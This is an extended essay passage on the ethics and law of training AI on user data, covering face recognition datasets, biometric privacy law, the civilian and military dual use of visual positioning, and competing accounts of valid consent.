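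In February 2017 Everalbum's Ever app added Friends, a feature that grouped photos by face and let users tag them. Friends at first used publicly available face recognition technology, but between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own. Its scripts discarded blurry, tiny and duplicate faces, and kept a face only if enough other images carried the same tag.

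When Everalbum built a dataset from users' photos in June 2018, it left out anyone who appeared to live in the European Union or in Illinois, Texas or Washington, the three states that had biometric privacy laws. It then submitted the recognition technology it developed with the dataset to a government laboratory for accuracy testing.

Everalbum trained the technology it sold on a different dataset, which it built in August 2019 from the photos of users who had turned face recognition on. A pop-up had asked these users whether they wanted Ever to use face recognition to make albums of them and their friends, but it did not mention training a product for other companies. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 people who answered the pop-up turned the feature off. Everalbum's business customers received the technology but not the photos.

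The FTC charged Everalbum with deceiving users in two ways. The company had implied that face recognition was off unless users turned it on, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them until at least October 2019. The FTC did not charge that training on customers' photos was unlawful in itself, but the settlement, announced in January 2021 and made final that May, required Everalbum to delete models trained on them. Everalbum also had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and the face embeddings it had made without express consent.

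### Flickr and MegaFace

Facebook and Ever trained recognition models on their own customers' photos. The photo-sharing site Flickr supplied training data to companies its users had never dealt with. A *New York Times* investigation, *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019), traced how the photos reached those companies.

In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, published a collection of 100 million photos and videos. Its creators wanted to help researchers who lacked the data of Google or Facebook. They did not notify users. They distributed links instead of the pictures so that a photo would drop out of the collection if its owner deleted it, but some researchers downloaded the images and passed on copies.

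In 2015 a team at the University of Washington used the collection to build MegaFace, which eventually held more than four million photos of about 672,000 people. Many were children, whom face recognition handles poorly. MegaFace began as a test, described in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015), in which an algorithm had to pick out a person from among a million faces. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017) describes a later version made for training. The team started with 40 million faces from 130,154 Flickr accounts and narrowed these down to about 4.7 million photos. Every account had more than 30 face photos, since a busy account is likely to show the same people repeatedly.

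More than 100 organisations took part in the university's MegaFace contest, including Google, the Chinese company SenseTime and the Russian company NtechLab. Customers of SenseTime have used its technology to monitor the Uighur minority in China, and people have used NtechLab's to identify strangers on the subway. SenseTime told the *Times* that it had used MegaFace only for academic purposes. NtechLab said that it had deleted the data and never trained its main algorithm on it. The evidence connects family photos with companies that sell surveillance technology, but it does not show that a particular photo trained a particular surveillance product.

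A mother in Illinois uploaded pictures of her children, Chloe and Jasper, to Flickr in 2005 and mostly forgot about the account. An uncle posted family reunion photos of a toddler, who was 15 when the *Times* told him about MegaFace. Nick Alt, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, chose Flickr because he could license his photos for noncommercial use only.

Those licences came from Creative Commons, a standard set of permissions for reusing copyrighted work. Harvey found about 467 million Flickr images under them in 2022, and 97% had at least one condition, such as crediting the photographer. The licences cover copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and the people in the picture have not agreed to anything.

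The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020 but could not recall copies already downloaded. DiveFace, a smaller set that researchers had made from MegaFace, was still online when Harvey checked in 2022.

### Voices

Voice recordings can train speaker recognition models, which identify who is talking, and speech recognition models, which identify what was said. In a sidebar to Bohannon's article, David Shultz explains that a voiceprint captures a person's accent and rhythm as well as the frequencies of their speech, which depend on things like the length of the vocal tract or a missing tooth. Developers can train a speaker recognition model with the triplet loss, using two clips of one speaker and one of another. A speech recognition model has to ignore most of these differences between speakers, and it needs recordings from many kinds of speaker, matched with the right words.

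In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely by default and of failing to honour some parents' deletion requests. Most of these children were probably just asking for a song or a joke, but the FTC noted that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices.

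In 2026 dozens of consumers sued Meta, alleging that it secretly stored private videos from its smart glasses to train AI models. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that they have added claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to the recording. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, someone talking on a train could supply training data because the passenger opposite was wearing the glasses.

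### What the law covers

In the United States, how well the law protects face and voice data depends largely on where a person lives. The strictest state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which legislators passed after a payment company that held many people's fingerprints went bankrupt. It forbids private companies to scan a person's face geometry or collect their voiceprint without consent. People can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company was reckless.

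The act does not cover ordinary photos. But a developer cannot train a recognition model on a photo without computing an embedding from it, so the developer would find it hard to argue that it only handled photos. Faye Jones, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the *Times* that running people's photos through a face recognition contest without notifying them broke the law. The University of Washington replied that the act applies to private entities and that the university is a public one.

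Two later developments have limited what the Illinois law can do. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained another set of face photos from Flickr, because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois. In 2024 the state amended the act so that a person can recover damages only once from a company that repeatedly scans their face in the same way.

Texas also requires consent, but only its attorney general can sue. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 over its photo tagging. A Texas law in force since January 2026 exempts AI training from the state's biometric rules unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. Under that law, a developer could train an age estimator on Texans' faces without their consent, but the biometric rules would still apply to a system like DeepFace once someone used it to identify people.

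The European Union treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive, and companies usually need explicit consent to process it. Since February 2025 its AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

The next test in the United States may be a lawsuit over NameTag, unreleased software from Meta. Two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, sued the company in September 2026, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. They accuse Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the software (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (The News International, 2026) puts the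 number of photos in the millions. Because Meta withdrew the feature before launch, the case is likely to depend on what the company did with the photos while building it.

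## What makes a capability dual-use

A model that suggests whom to tag in a wedding photo could also pick a suspect out of a crowd. People often call an ability like this dual-use, but the term can have two meanings, and the same use may fit one and not the other.

### Military uses and harmful uses

In export control, a dual-use item is one that can serve both civilian and military purposes. European Union law applies the term to goods, software and technology. Governments that restrict weapons sales also restrict some dual-use goods, such as certain lasers and machine tools, because armies want them too.

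In the life sciences, research is dual-use if it could be used for both good and harm. An experiment on how a virus spreads between mammals might help people design vaccines, but it might also help someone start an epidemic. It would be dual-use in this sense even if no military were interested in it.

Using a face search app to stalk a stranger is civilian but harmful. Using positioning software to find a wounded soldier is military, but most people would call it beneficial. Policing doesn't fit neatly into either the civilian-military distinction or the beneficial-harmful one, as when SenseTime's customers used its face recognition to monitor Uighurs. The broad definition covers all of these cases because it includes military, policing and harmful purposes. It doesn't imply that every military use is wrong.

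Dual use describes what a capability can do, whereas repurposing means using data or a model for something other than its original purpose. The photo app Ever repurposed its customers' pictures by using them to train face recognition that it sold to businesses. Repurposing can be harmless, for instance if a company trains a recipe recommender on chat logs it kept for fixing bugs. A mapping drone designed from the start for both farmers and armies is dual-use even though nobody has repurposed anything.

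Misuse is wrongful use, judged by the law, the maker's terms or morality. A criminal who uses a coding agent to break into a hospital's network misuses the agent by all three standards. An army that buys positioning software under contract breaks no terms, although someone whose data helped train the software might still object.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, improves work across most of the economy. These technologies are nearly always dual-use, because their many uses include war. But a dual-use technology can be very narrow. Uranium enrichment has few uses beyond supplying power stations and bombs.

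### Intention, possibility and actual use

It is less obvious what makes a capability dual-use. The test might be whether its makers intended both kinds of use, whether both are possible, or whether someone has actually used it for both.

A developer's intentions are a poor test of whether face recognition is dual-use. When Facebook's researchers described DeepFace in 2014, the company's head of AI research presented it as a way to protect people's privacy in photos. By that test, DeepFace would not have been dual-use, but a nearly identical model would have been if another company had sold it to the police. Intentions are also hard for outsiders to check, and a company can change its mind about its customers without changing the model.

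If a capability counted as dual-use only after police or armies had used it, a face recognition system would get the label on the day a police force first ran it. That would be too late for anyone who wanted to weigh the risk before uploading photos. Police forces and armies also don't always disclose which systems they use.

The test for dual use is more useful if it requires that someone could turn the ability to the second purpose without much further work, and that the ability would make them noticeably better at that purpose than the tools they already have. Counting every ability that could serve a second purpose would include far too much, since armies use spreadsheets and burglars use maps. A spreadsheet meets the first condition but not the second. DeepFace met both in 2014, when it was almost as good as people at matching faces and could do it millions of times over.

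Under the second condition, whether a capability is dual-use depends on the date and on who would use it. A face recognition model as good as DeepFace would add little for a police force today, but it might still help a stalker who has nothing better. That seems right, although it means nobody can tell whether a model is dual-use by inspecting the model alone.

Coding assistants meet both conditions easily. Finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so training a model to do the first tends to teach it the second. For example, Grok 4.5 is built for coding and also did well in SpaceXAI's tests of exploiting known software flaws.

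On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a stronger result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. It ran the models with their safeguards off and without active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, so a real company with a security team would be harder to break into. Programmers who use these models every day mostly ask for ordinary features, such as a working login page.

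### How a camera can stand in for GPS

Camera-based positioning is a harder case than coding because its makers first offered it to the public as part of a game. A GPS receiver calculates its location from the timing of satellite radio signals. These signals are weak, so an enemy can jam them with noise or "spoof" them by broadcasting false ones, and tall buildings block and reflect them. A visual positioning system (VPS) finds a location by comparing camera images with a stored model of the place, so it needs no satellites.

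The geometry is simple in two dimensions. Take a flat map marked in metres, and a camera that points due north. The map shows a statue at (0, 20), which is 20 metres north of the map's centre, and a doorway at (10, 20), which is 10 metres east of the statue. The camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, which means that an object appears

1,000 × (distance to the side ÷ distance ahead)

pixels from the middle of the picture.

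Suppose the software finds the statue 200 pixels left of the middle and the doorway 300 pixels right of it. The two landmarks are 500 pixels apart in the picture and 10 metres apart on the map, so the camera must be 1,000 × 10 ÷ 500 = 20 metres south of them. At that distance, 200 pixels is 4 metres, so the camera is 4 metres east of the statue, at (4, 0). If the measurement of the 500-pixel gap were off by 10 pixels, the estimated distance would be off by about 40 centimetres.

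A real camera can also tilt and turn, so the software must find six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Each landmark provides two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the picture, so the minimum is three landmarks. Systems use many more because some matches will be wrong. DroneXL (2026), a news site about drones, gives the minimum as two, which is correct if the device's motion sensors already show which way is down.

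The hard part is building the stored model. *Large Geospatial Model* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) explains how Niantic, the developer of Pokémon Go, built one from scans that players made on their phones. Each scan holds hundreds of images with position data, taken on foot and often in places cars cannot reach. By late 2024 the company had scans of 10 million locations, and its visual positioning system (VPS) worked at more than a million of them.

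Some of these maps are conventional 3D reconstructions. Others are small neural networks, each trained on images of one place, that store its layout in their weights. From a new picture of that place, the network can work out the camera's position to within centimetres. Niantic had trained more than 50 million of these networks, with over 150 trillion weights in total.

These local networks cannot handle views unlike the ones they trained on. If every scan of a church shows the front, the church's network cannot help someone standing behind it. Brachmann and Prisacariu proposed a single large geospatial model that would learn what the back of a church usually looks like from scans of thousands of churches, and apply that to churches that had been only partly scanned.

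This proposal matters for military use because a network trained on a fountain in Rotterdam could help an army only in Rotterdam, while a model that has learned from many cities how buildings look from unfamiliar angles could help in a city that no player ever scanned. Brian McClendon, the chief technology officer of Niantic Spatial, which now owns the technology, described a similar plan to Gioino (2026) in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots*. He called the players' data "very high-quality ground training data" for use with lower-quality data, so that the models can eventually work from poor images alone.

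### From Pokémon Go to Vantor

Niantic's founder, John Hanke, and McClendon had earlier built a mapping company called Keyhole. In 2003 Keyhole took money from In-Q-Tel, a CIA-funded investment firm, which said that year that Keyhole's services were supporting American troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned its work into Google Earth. Hanke started Niantic inside Google in 2010 and took it independent in 2015, a year before Pokémon Go came out. The founders therefore knew the military market for maps, but this isn't evidence that they designed the game for it.

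In June 2020 Niantic was preparing a feature that would let Pokémon Go players upload 3D scans of real places. Carter and Egliston (2020) warned at the time, in *Why Pokémon Go's plan to 3D-scan the world is dangerous*, about games companies that harvest data on their players' surroundings for profit. By 2021 the feature was running, and players could receive in-game items for walking around a PokéStop, a real landmark that the game uses as a supply point, and filming it with their phones.

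Scanning was optional, and Niantic asked separately for permission to keep the footage. Players who agreed accepted extra terms that gave the company a transferable and sublicensable licence, so it could pass the scans to other companies. Whether accepting those terms counted as valid consent to military uses is an ethical question. Brachmann and Prisacariu note at the start of their article that walking around playing the game does not train a model, so the relevant contributors are only the players who scanned.

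In 2025 Scopely, a games company ultimately owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, bought Niantic's games, including Pokémon Go, for $3.5 billion. Niantic's mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, and kept the scans. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku, a games news site, that Pokémon Go's scanning feature and the sharing of its data ended as part of the move to Scopely.

On 16 December 2025, Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, a contractor to American defence and intelligence agencies that was called Maxar Intelligence until that October. Vantor's customers include the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with maps and imagery. The companies said they would combine Vantor's Raptor software with Niantic Spatial's VPS (Vantor, 2025). Raptor finds a drone's position by matching its camera feed to 3D terrain that Vantor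 built from satellite pictures, and VPS does the same for cameras on the ground. Together, they let a drone and a person below it share coordinates when GPS is down.

Niantic Spatial's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026) describes the companies' combined system in more detail. A VPS has usually needed a rough starting position, often from GPS, to narrow down which part of its map to search. Because the combined system is meant to work without GPS, Vantor's terrain data helps to supply that position. In early tests the system cut the error by up to 70%, to roughly 1.5 metres in many cases, compared with about 5 metres for ordinary GPS. It works poorly under dense trees, inside buildings it has no pictures of, and over deserts or open sea. Niantic Spatial's product manager, Tory Smith, included a "soldier-borne device" among the things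 that could use it.

Niantic Spatial now sells openly to armed forces. Its website lists robotics, defence, and oil and gas as its main markets, and explains that American defence agencies can buy its VPS without a separate competition. In a company article, *The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale*, Hayden (2026) pitches the same model for command and control "in defense or enterprise contexts". Coco Robotics is adding the VPS to about 1,000 robots that deliver food in cities such as Los Angeles and Helsinki.

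This capability therefore became dual-use at different times under the three tests. Both uses were possible from early on, and before the Vantor deal, 404 Media quoted a Niantic executive as saying that "adding amplitude to war is obviously an issue". By the end of 2025, both uses were also intended. The capability is actually in use in food robots, but Niantic Spatial told Kotaku in June 2026 that the Vantor agreement was still in its "very early stages", and neither company has said that soldiers are using the combined system in the field. Only the test of possibility could have helped a player in 2021 work out what a scan might lead to.

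### What the scans contributed

The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* connected the scans with the defence partnership in June 2026, and the story spread widely. Some versions overstated the connection. The A.V. Club (2026) corrected a claim that game data had trained drones, explaining that the data had trained models that other systems use.

Niantic Spatial has admitted to *Trouw* that it trained an "early version" of its model on the scans, according to NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026). It told Gioino that it had built its first VPS from scans in games. It also told Kotaku that ground scans were "one component" in training its foundation models, which customers in a range of sectors are using. Because it did not limit this to an early version, the scans probably helped to train at least some of what the company sells now.

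Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its agreement with Vantor does not include sharing the scans, and Vantor told *Trouw* that it would not use the game's data. But Vantor declined to say whether the model it plans to deploy had been trained on the scans. Kotaku reports a wider denial, that game data played no part in creating the model, but NL Times and DroneXL, which both summarised *Trouw* directly, give the narrower denial about using the data.

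The admissions and the denials can all be true, because Niantic Spatial could supply a model that learned from players' scans without handing over any scans. In its defence, the company told Kotaku that the models are not a copy of the scans or a way to access them. This should reassure players who worry that Vantor can see their footage, but not those who object to having helped at all.

Android Authority concluded that nothing directly links Vantor's work to the players' scans, and that is still a fair summary of the public evidence for the model Vantor will use. Niantic Spatial hasn't said whether it replaced the early version with one trained from scratch on other data or continued training the old one.

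Reports also disagree on how much players supplied. NL Times and DroneXL both report about 30 billion scans, but the figure is almost certainly a count of images. Niantic Spatial's website describes more than 30 billion "posed" images, meaning images with a known camera position and direction, and Gioino reports 30 billion images but only hundreds of millions of scans. Brachmann and Prisacariu put the rate at about a million scans a week. At that rate, 30 billion scans would take nearly 600 years. Collecting 200 million scans would take about four years, and at 150 images per scan they would contain 30 billion images.

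Some of the 30 billion images may not be from players, since the company says they come from both ground and overhead sensors. It has not published the players' share.

The ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, of the Dutch university TU Delft, argued in *Trouw* that the system could not have developed so quickly without the players. This is plausible, because the first version depended on them, but nobody has published a measurement of their contribution. Niantic Spatial could provide one by training a model without the players' scans and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained on them, in places that no player had visited. The players' contribution to any military use would be slight if the difference were a few centimetres, but large if the model without scans failed in narrow streets.

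### Whether a military use is a harmful one

Van den Hoven thinks the companies misled the players, but he does not condemn the technology. He told *Trouw* that it would be good if it helped Ukraine win a just war against an aggressor. The argument is roughly that a country may defend itself against an unjust attack, and camera-based positioning lets its drones find their way when the attacker jams GPS, so contributing to that technology can be contributing to something good.

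Each step of van den Hoven's argument is reasonable, but the conclusion covers only the defender's drones. DroneXL reports that FirePoint, a Ukrainian company, went through seven generations of navigation in about three years and ended up with a cheap night camera that matches the terrain below. It also reports that a downed Russian drone had been matching its camera feed to stored images. Both sides have the ability, but only one of them can be fighting justly in van den Hoven's sense. He himself worries that the system could fall into the wrong hands.

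Players can disagree about who should use the models their scans help train. Floris De Hingh, a 34-year-old Dutch player who had scanned the inside of his apartment, told *Trouw* that he strongly opposed the American war against Iran and was worried by Vantor's work with the US military. Another player might be proud to have helped the same military. Someone who scans a statue cannot choose which wars the resulting model will be used in, and in practice neither can a company that has sold the model to a large military. Niantic Spatial says it works with its customers to ensure responsible use, with respect for human rights, but it had no new information to share when *Trouw* asked about the defence partnership.

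### Chatbots in armed forces

The companies behind the best-known chatbots also supply armed forces. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). These contracts cover services for government, not the consumer apps, but both use models from the same families.

In February 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic publicly disagreed over the terms for using the company's models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks and said it had kept limits on similar uses. So the same kind of model can reach an army under different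 restrictions depending on who made it, and the people who chat with these assistants have no say in the terms.

Nothing public shows how much those people's data contributed to what the armed forces get. Ratings of a chatbot's manner, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that helped train GPT-4o, have little obvious connection to planning a military operation. Users' code is more likely to have contributed, since SpaceXAI says data from Cursor's users made Grok 4.5 better at coding, but the company has not published a comparison with a model trained without that data. The UK AI Security Institute tested what OpenAI's models could do to a network, but not which training data gave them that ability.

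## What valid consent to training requires

A company that trains on its users' chats may not have asked them first, and people disagree about whether it had to.

### Whether training needs permission

Painters learn from other painters, and nobody thinks they need permission. If training a model is also a kind of learning, it is hard to see why a company should need permission either. The philosopher James McIntyre takes up this problem in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard summarises and criticises his two arguments in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

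McIntyre doubts that creators have rights as strong as patent rights, which would require anyone who wants to learn from a work to get the creator's permission. If creators did have such rights, people could still learn freely, because their right to freedom of thought would usually outweigh the creator's right. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing would outweigh the creator's right against AI training.

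He puts more weight on a comparison with art galleries. Just as a gallery may admit visitors and ban cameras, a website's owner may admit human readers and block crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. Creators would get protection by negotiating with the owner. Bozenhard objects that most artists have little leverage over a prestigious gallery or a popular platform, and that the platform may itself want the material. Meta, for example, trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007.

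The gallery argument works even less well for interaction data, because the company that owns the space also collects the data. When a programmer undoes an edit in Cursor, McIntyre's argument implies that Cursor could keep outside crawlers away from the record of that action, but the programmer would have no claim against Cursor.

Bozenhard proposes a different ground, which he calls inspirational responsibility. We can praise or blame people for how they draw on others' work and ask them for their reasons, but we can't do this with a model. He thinks that difference could justify restricting training while leaving human learning alone. But the people who choose the training data can give reasons for their choice. Bozenhard anticipates this reply but answers only that responsibility might then be spread too widely. He also leaves open what right creators would have. Goetze (2024), in *AI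 Art is Theft*, goes further, concluding that AI image generators involve an unethical theft of labour.

All three write about creative works, and a user's question about a rash is not a creative work. A better reason to ask permission for interaction data is that users hand it over to get something done. One difficulty for this view is that doctors learn from every patient without asking, and few patients mind. But a doctor's skill stays with one person, who is bound by confidentiality, whereas a company can copy a trained model and sell it to customers the user has never heard of. Permission therefore matters most when a company uses material from one service to build a product for unrelated purposes, and least for things like fixing a crash, which users expect as part of the service.

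### The conditions of consent

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. On the usual view, informed consent has four conditions. The person receives the facts that matter to the decision (disclosure), grasps them (understanding), chooses without coercion or manipulation (voluntariness), and does something that gives permission (authorisation). The person must also be capable of making the decision, which is why parents consent for young children.

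Several of the earlier cases fail at least one condition. The Amazon drivers' consent to Netradyne's cameras was not fully voluntary, because their jobs depended on it. The Ever app's pop-up did not disclose enough. GitHub announced its new default publicly, but users who took no action had not authorised it.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish a person's actual authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. Accepting terms of service is usually the second kind. Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), in *Data Agency Theory*, point out that users can only accept or reject such terms as a whole. One of their examples is Crisis Text Line, an American suicide hotline that works by text message. In 2022 *Politico* reported that the hotline had used its conversations to train a customer service chatbot for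 a for-profit spin-off. The hotline replied that its users had accepted terms allowing it to use the data for business purposes. But someone texting a suicide hotline is in no state to study a contract, so these users almost certainly lacked the understanding that valid consent requires.

Notifying users about training does not establish that they consent to it. Silence can sometimes count as agreement, as when a chairperson asks whether anyone objects and nobody speaks, because everyone in the room hears the question, knows how silence will count, and can easily object. An opt-out email that arrives among a hundred others doesn't meet those conditions. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of the public and AI practitioners, notes that lay users are often not fully aware of what they have agreed to. A screen that makes the user choose yes or no before continuing would be much better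 evidence of agreement.

The law can also permit training without consent. European companies often rely on a "legitimate interest", a good reason to use the data that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The company makes that judgement itself, though regulators and courts can review it. Even if the company is right, its users have not consented, and it shouldn't tell them they have.

### The argument from unforeseen use

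Suppose someone did give valid consent to a game or a photo app. There is a simple argument that this doesn't extend to military or police use:

1. Consent covers only the uses that the person could have foreseen when giving it.
2. People who joined the game or app could not have foreseen that an army or police force would use a model trained on their data.
3. So their consent to the game or app does not cover that use.

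The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is too strict. UK Biobank, a British research collection, recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They gave blood samples, measurements and access to their health records for research that nobody had yet designed. In 2018 Google researchers used retinal photographs from the collection to train a model that predicts the risk of heart disease, a use that hardly any volunteer could have foreseen. The volunteers had given what ethicists call *broad consent*, agreement to a range of future uses within stated limits, and many ethicists accept it as valid.

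UK Biobank's volunteers knew that the research had to be related to health and in the public interest, that UK Biobank would control access, and that they could withdraw. So a better first premise is that consent covers only uses within limits the person understood. The argument still works with this premise, since a player who agrees to help map landmarks has not been told of any limits that plainly include use by armies.

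Some critics reject broad consent because nobody can understand a use that hasn't been specified. On this view, almost no consent that AI companies obtain for training a general-purpose model would be valid, because the model has so many possible uses.

Valid consent also requires more than a broadly worded form. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe with a high rate of diabetes. The consent form mentioned studying the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", which arguably covered schizophrenia, but the members understood that the research was about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, which some members found deeply offensive. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the blood.

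Another objection to the first premise is that people often consent to things they can't foresee. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug accepts unknown side effects, so perhaps a player can accept unknown uses. But unlike a side effect, the sale of a model to a defence contractor is a company's decision, and the company could ask its users first. A volunteer who accepts a trial's unknown risks hasn't agreed to let the laboratory sell her blood cells.

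Whether the second premise is true depends on the date. Now that the US Defense Department's contracts with chatbot makers are public, anyone who follows the news could foresee that a chatbot's maker might supply an army. But consent requires users to authorise a use as well as be able to foresee it. If being able to foresee a use were enough, a company could widen everyone's consent by issuing a press release. Similarly, a cyclist who leaves a bicycle at the station can foresee that someone may steal it, but hasn't consented to the theft.

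Training can require a person's consent even when their contribution is very small. A single photo album makes almost no difference to a large face recognition model, so someone could object that its owner's consent isn't needed. But the same reasoning applies to every contributor, so it would let the company take data from millions of people whose combined contribution it clearly values. Petition organisers also need permission to add a name, even if 100,000 people have already signed and one more changes nothing.

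The petition comparison has a limit. A signature publicly expresses support and a training example doesn't, so a player who objects to helping the military is not being made to endorse it. The small size of the player's contribution therefore does weaken the complaint, and it may be a reason not to expect much compensation. But it is a poor reason not to ask for consent, since asking millions of users one question in an app takes very little effort.

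### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that relies less on individual consent. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that information moves appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. She describes each flow of information by whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. For example, if a patient tells a doctor in confidence about a drinking problem, the doctor can tell a specialist within the norms of medicine, but telling the patient's employer breaks those norms because the recipient and the terms have changed.

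The theory explains why the Crisis Text Line case shocked people even though users had accepted the terms. The conversations moved from emergency help to commercial product development. It also explains why few people mind when a spelling checker learns from their corrections, because the corrections stay in the setting where people made them.

But contextual integrity is about where information goes, and a model can transfer an ability without transferring the information it was trained on. Floris De Hingh, the Pokémon Go player who was worried by Vantor's military work, could accept that Vantor never saw his scans and still object that they had helped. A defender of the theory can reply that the terms on which the scans were shared included a purpose, such as improving a game, and that training for defence customers broke those terms. That seems right, but then the objection depends mostly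 on the purpose the player agreed to, so the theory again relies on consent.

Judging training by existing norms is also difficult because chatbots are only a few years old and people have not settled what is normal. If companies train on everything for long enough, users may come to expect it. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old one did, so people can criticize a practice even after everyone has got used to it. People can disagree about those purposes too, especially for a product used as a search engine, a tutor and a confidant.

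### Data agency theory

Ajmani and colleagues think the problem is that consent is treated as a matter between one person and one company. They define data agency as a person's capacity to shape what happens with the data they create. Their theory has two premises. The first is that consent policies determine how much agency whole groups have, since everyone on a platform gets the same terms. The second is that agency is a matter of justice. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that justice requires ending institutions' oppression of groups as well as distributing goods fairly. They conclude that consent procedures should give contributors agency in a way that minimises how much data collectors oppress them.

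Under data agency theory, we assess an opt-out default by what all of GitHub's individual users can do, rather than by whether one programmer saw the notice and could have found the setting. Users can switch training off or leave, but they can't propose a term that lets the company train a coding assistant and bars it from selling the result for offensive hacking. They might have that influence if they could elect representatives to negotiate the terms.

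The weak point is the idea that contributors are a group in Young's sense. Young was mainly concerned with groups such as women or racial minorities, whose members share a social position that affects much of their lives. Cursor's users include hobbyists and engineers at large banks, who may have little in common beyond the editor. If they voted to let their data train military software, a pacifist among them would lose control of her own data despite having a vote. The theory defines agency as something an individual has and protects it through groups, but it doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The best solution may be for representatives to negotiate the terms while each person keeps the right to refuse.

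### Why one person cannot consent for another

A user may tell a chatbot about a friend's depression, upload a photo of a nephew, or scan a flat that someone else also lives in. The user may validly consent for themselves, but consenting means giving up a claim one has, and nobody can give up another person's claim without the authority to do so. Parents have that authority over young children, within limits, and an executor has some authority over a dead person's papers, but the uncle who put a toddler's reunion photos on Flickr had neither kind.

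People talk about their friends constantly, and no one thinks they need signed consent. The friend's claim is mostly about how the information is used afterward. Asking a chatbot how to support a depressed friend is a lot like asking a sister, except that the sister doesn't use the conversation to build a product. So the user can be within her rights in describing her friend, while the company still lacks the friend's permission to train on the description.

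Companies can reduce the problem by removing names and faces, though a story may identify someone without a name, and one person's data can reveal things about others who appear nowhere in it. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) considers collective consent as an alternative to individual agreement, using bodies like the works councils that represent employees in company decisions in some European countries. Employees can elect a works council because it is known who they are, but nobody has a list of the people mentioned in chats, so a regulator or a court is more likely to end up speaking for them.

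### The player who ticked the extra box

The Pokémon Go scans are a hard case because players did much more than leave a setting alone. They accepted a separate, transferable and sublicensable licence, which was a clear act of authorisation. The choice also looks voluntary for adults, since they could play without scanning and the only reward was some in-game items.

The company's best argument is that the players gave something away. A person who donates a car to a charity can't complain if the charity sells it to someone they dislike. A transferable licence is similar, because a player who accepts one has notice that other companies may end up using the scan. On this view, the player can validly consent without foreseeing any particular use.

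The comparison with giving away a car is reasonable for ordinary commercial uses. A player who accepted those terms has little ground to complain that food delivery robots now navigate with the same technology. The comparison is weaker for military use, because everyone knows what giving away a car involves, but few players know what "sublicensable" means, and fewer still would have connected a request to film a statue with navigation for soldiers. A player could have looked up the founders' earlier link to the CIA, but nobody should have to do that before filming a statue. The scanning feature also ended before the company announced its partnership with Vantor, so players did not know about that deal when they scanned.

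The licence may also not be the main issue. If Vantor never gets the scans, and Niantic Spatial instead trains its own model on them and sells access, the players' consent has to cover training a model for defence customers. A clause about transferring footage doesn't clearly do that. It is fair to say that the players validly agreed to scanning, mapping and some commercial reuse, but probably not to military use. Niantic Spatial could have asked them again before it began selling to armed forces, which is harder now that another company runs the game.

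### Character.AI's users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Its developer filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. According to state attorneys general, the developer's data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

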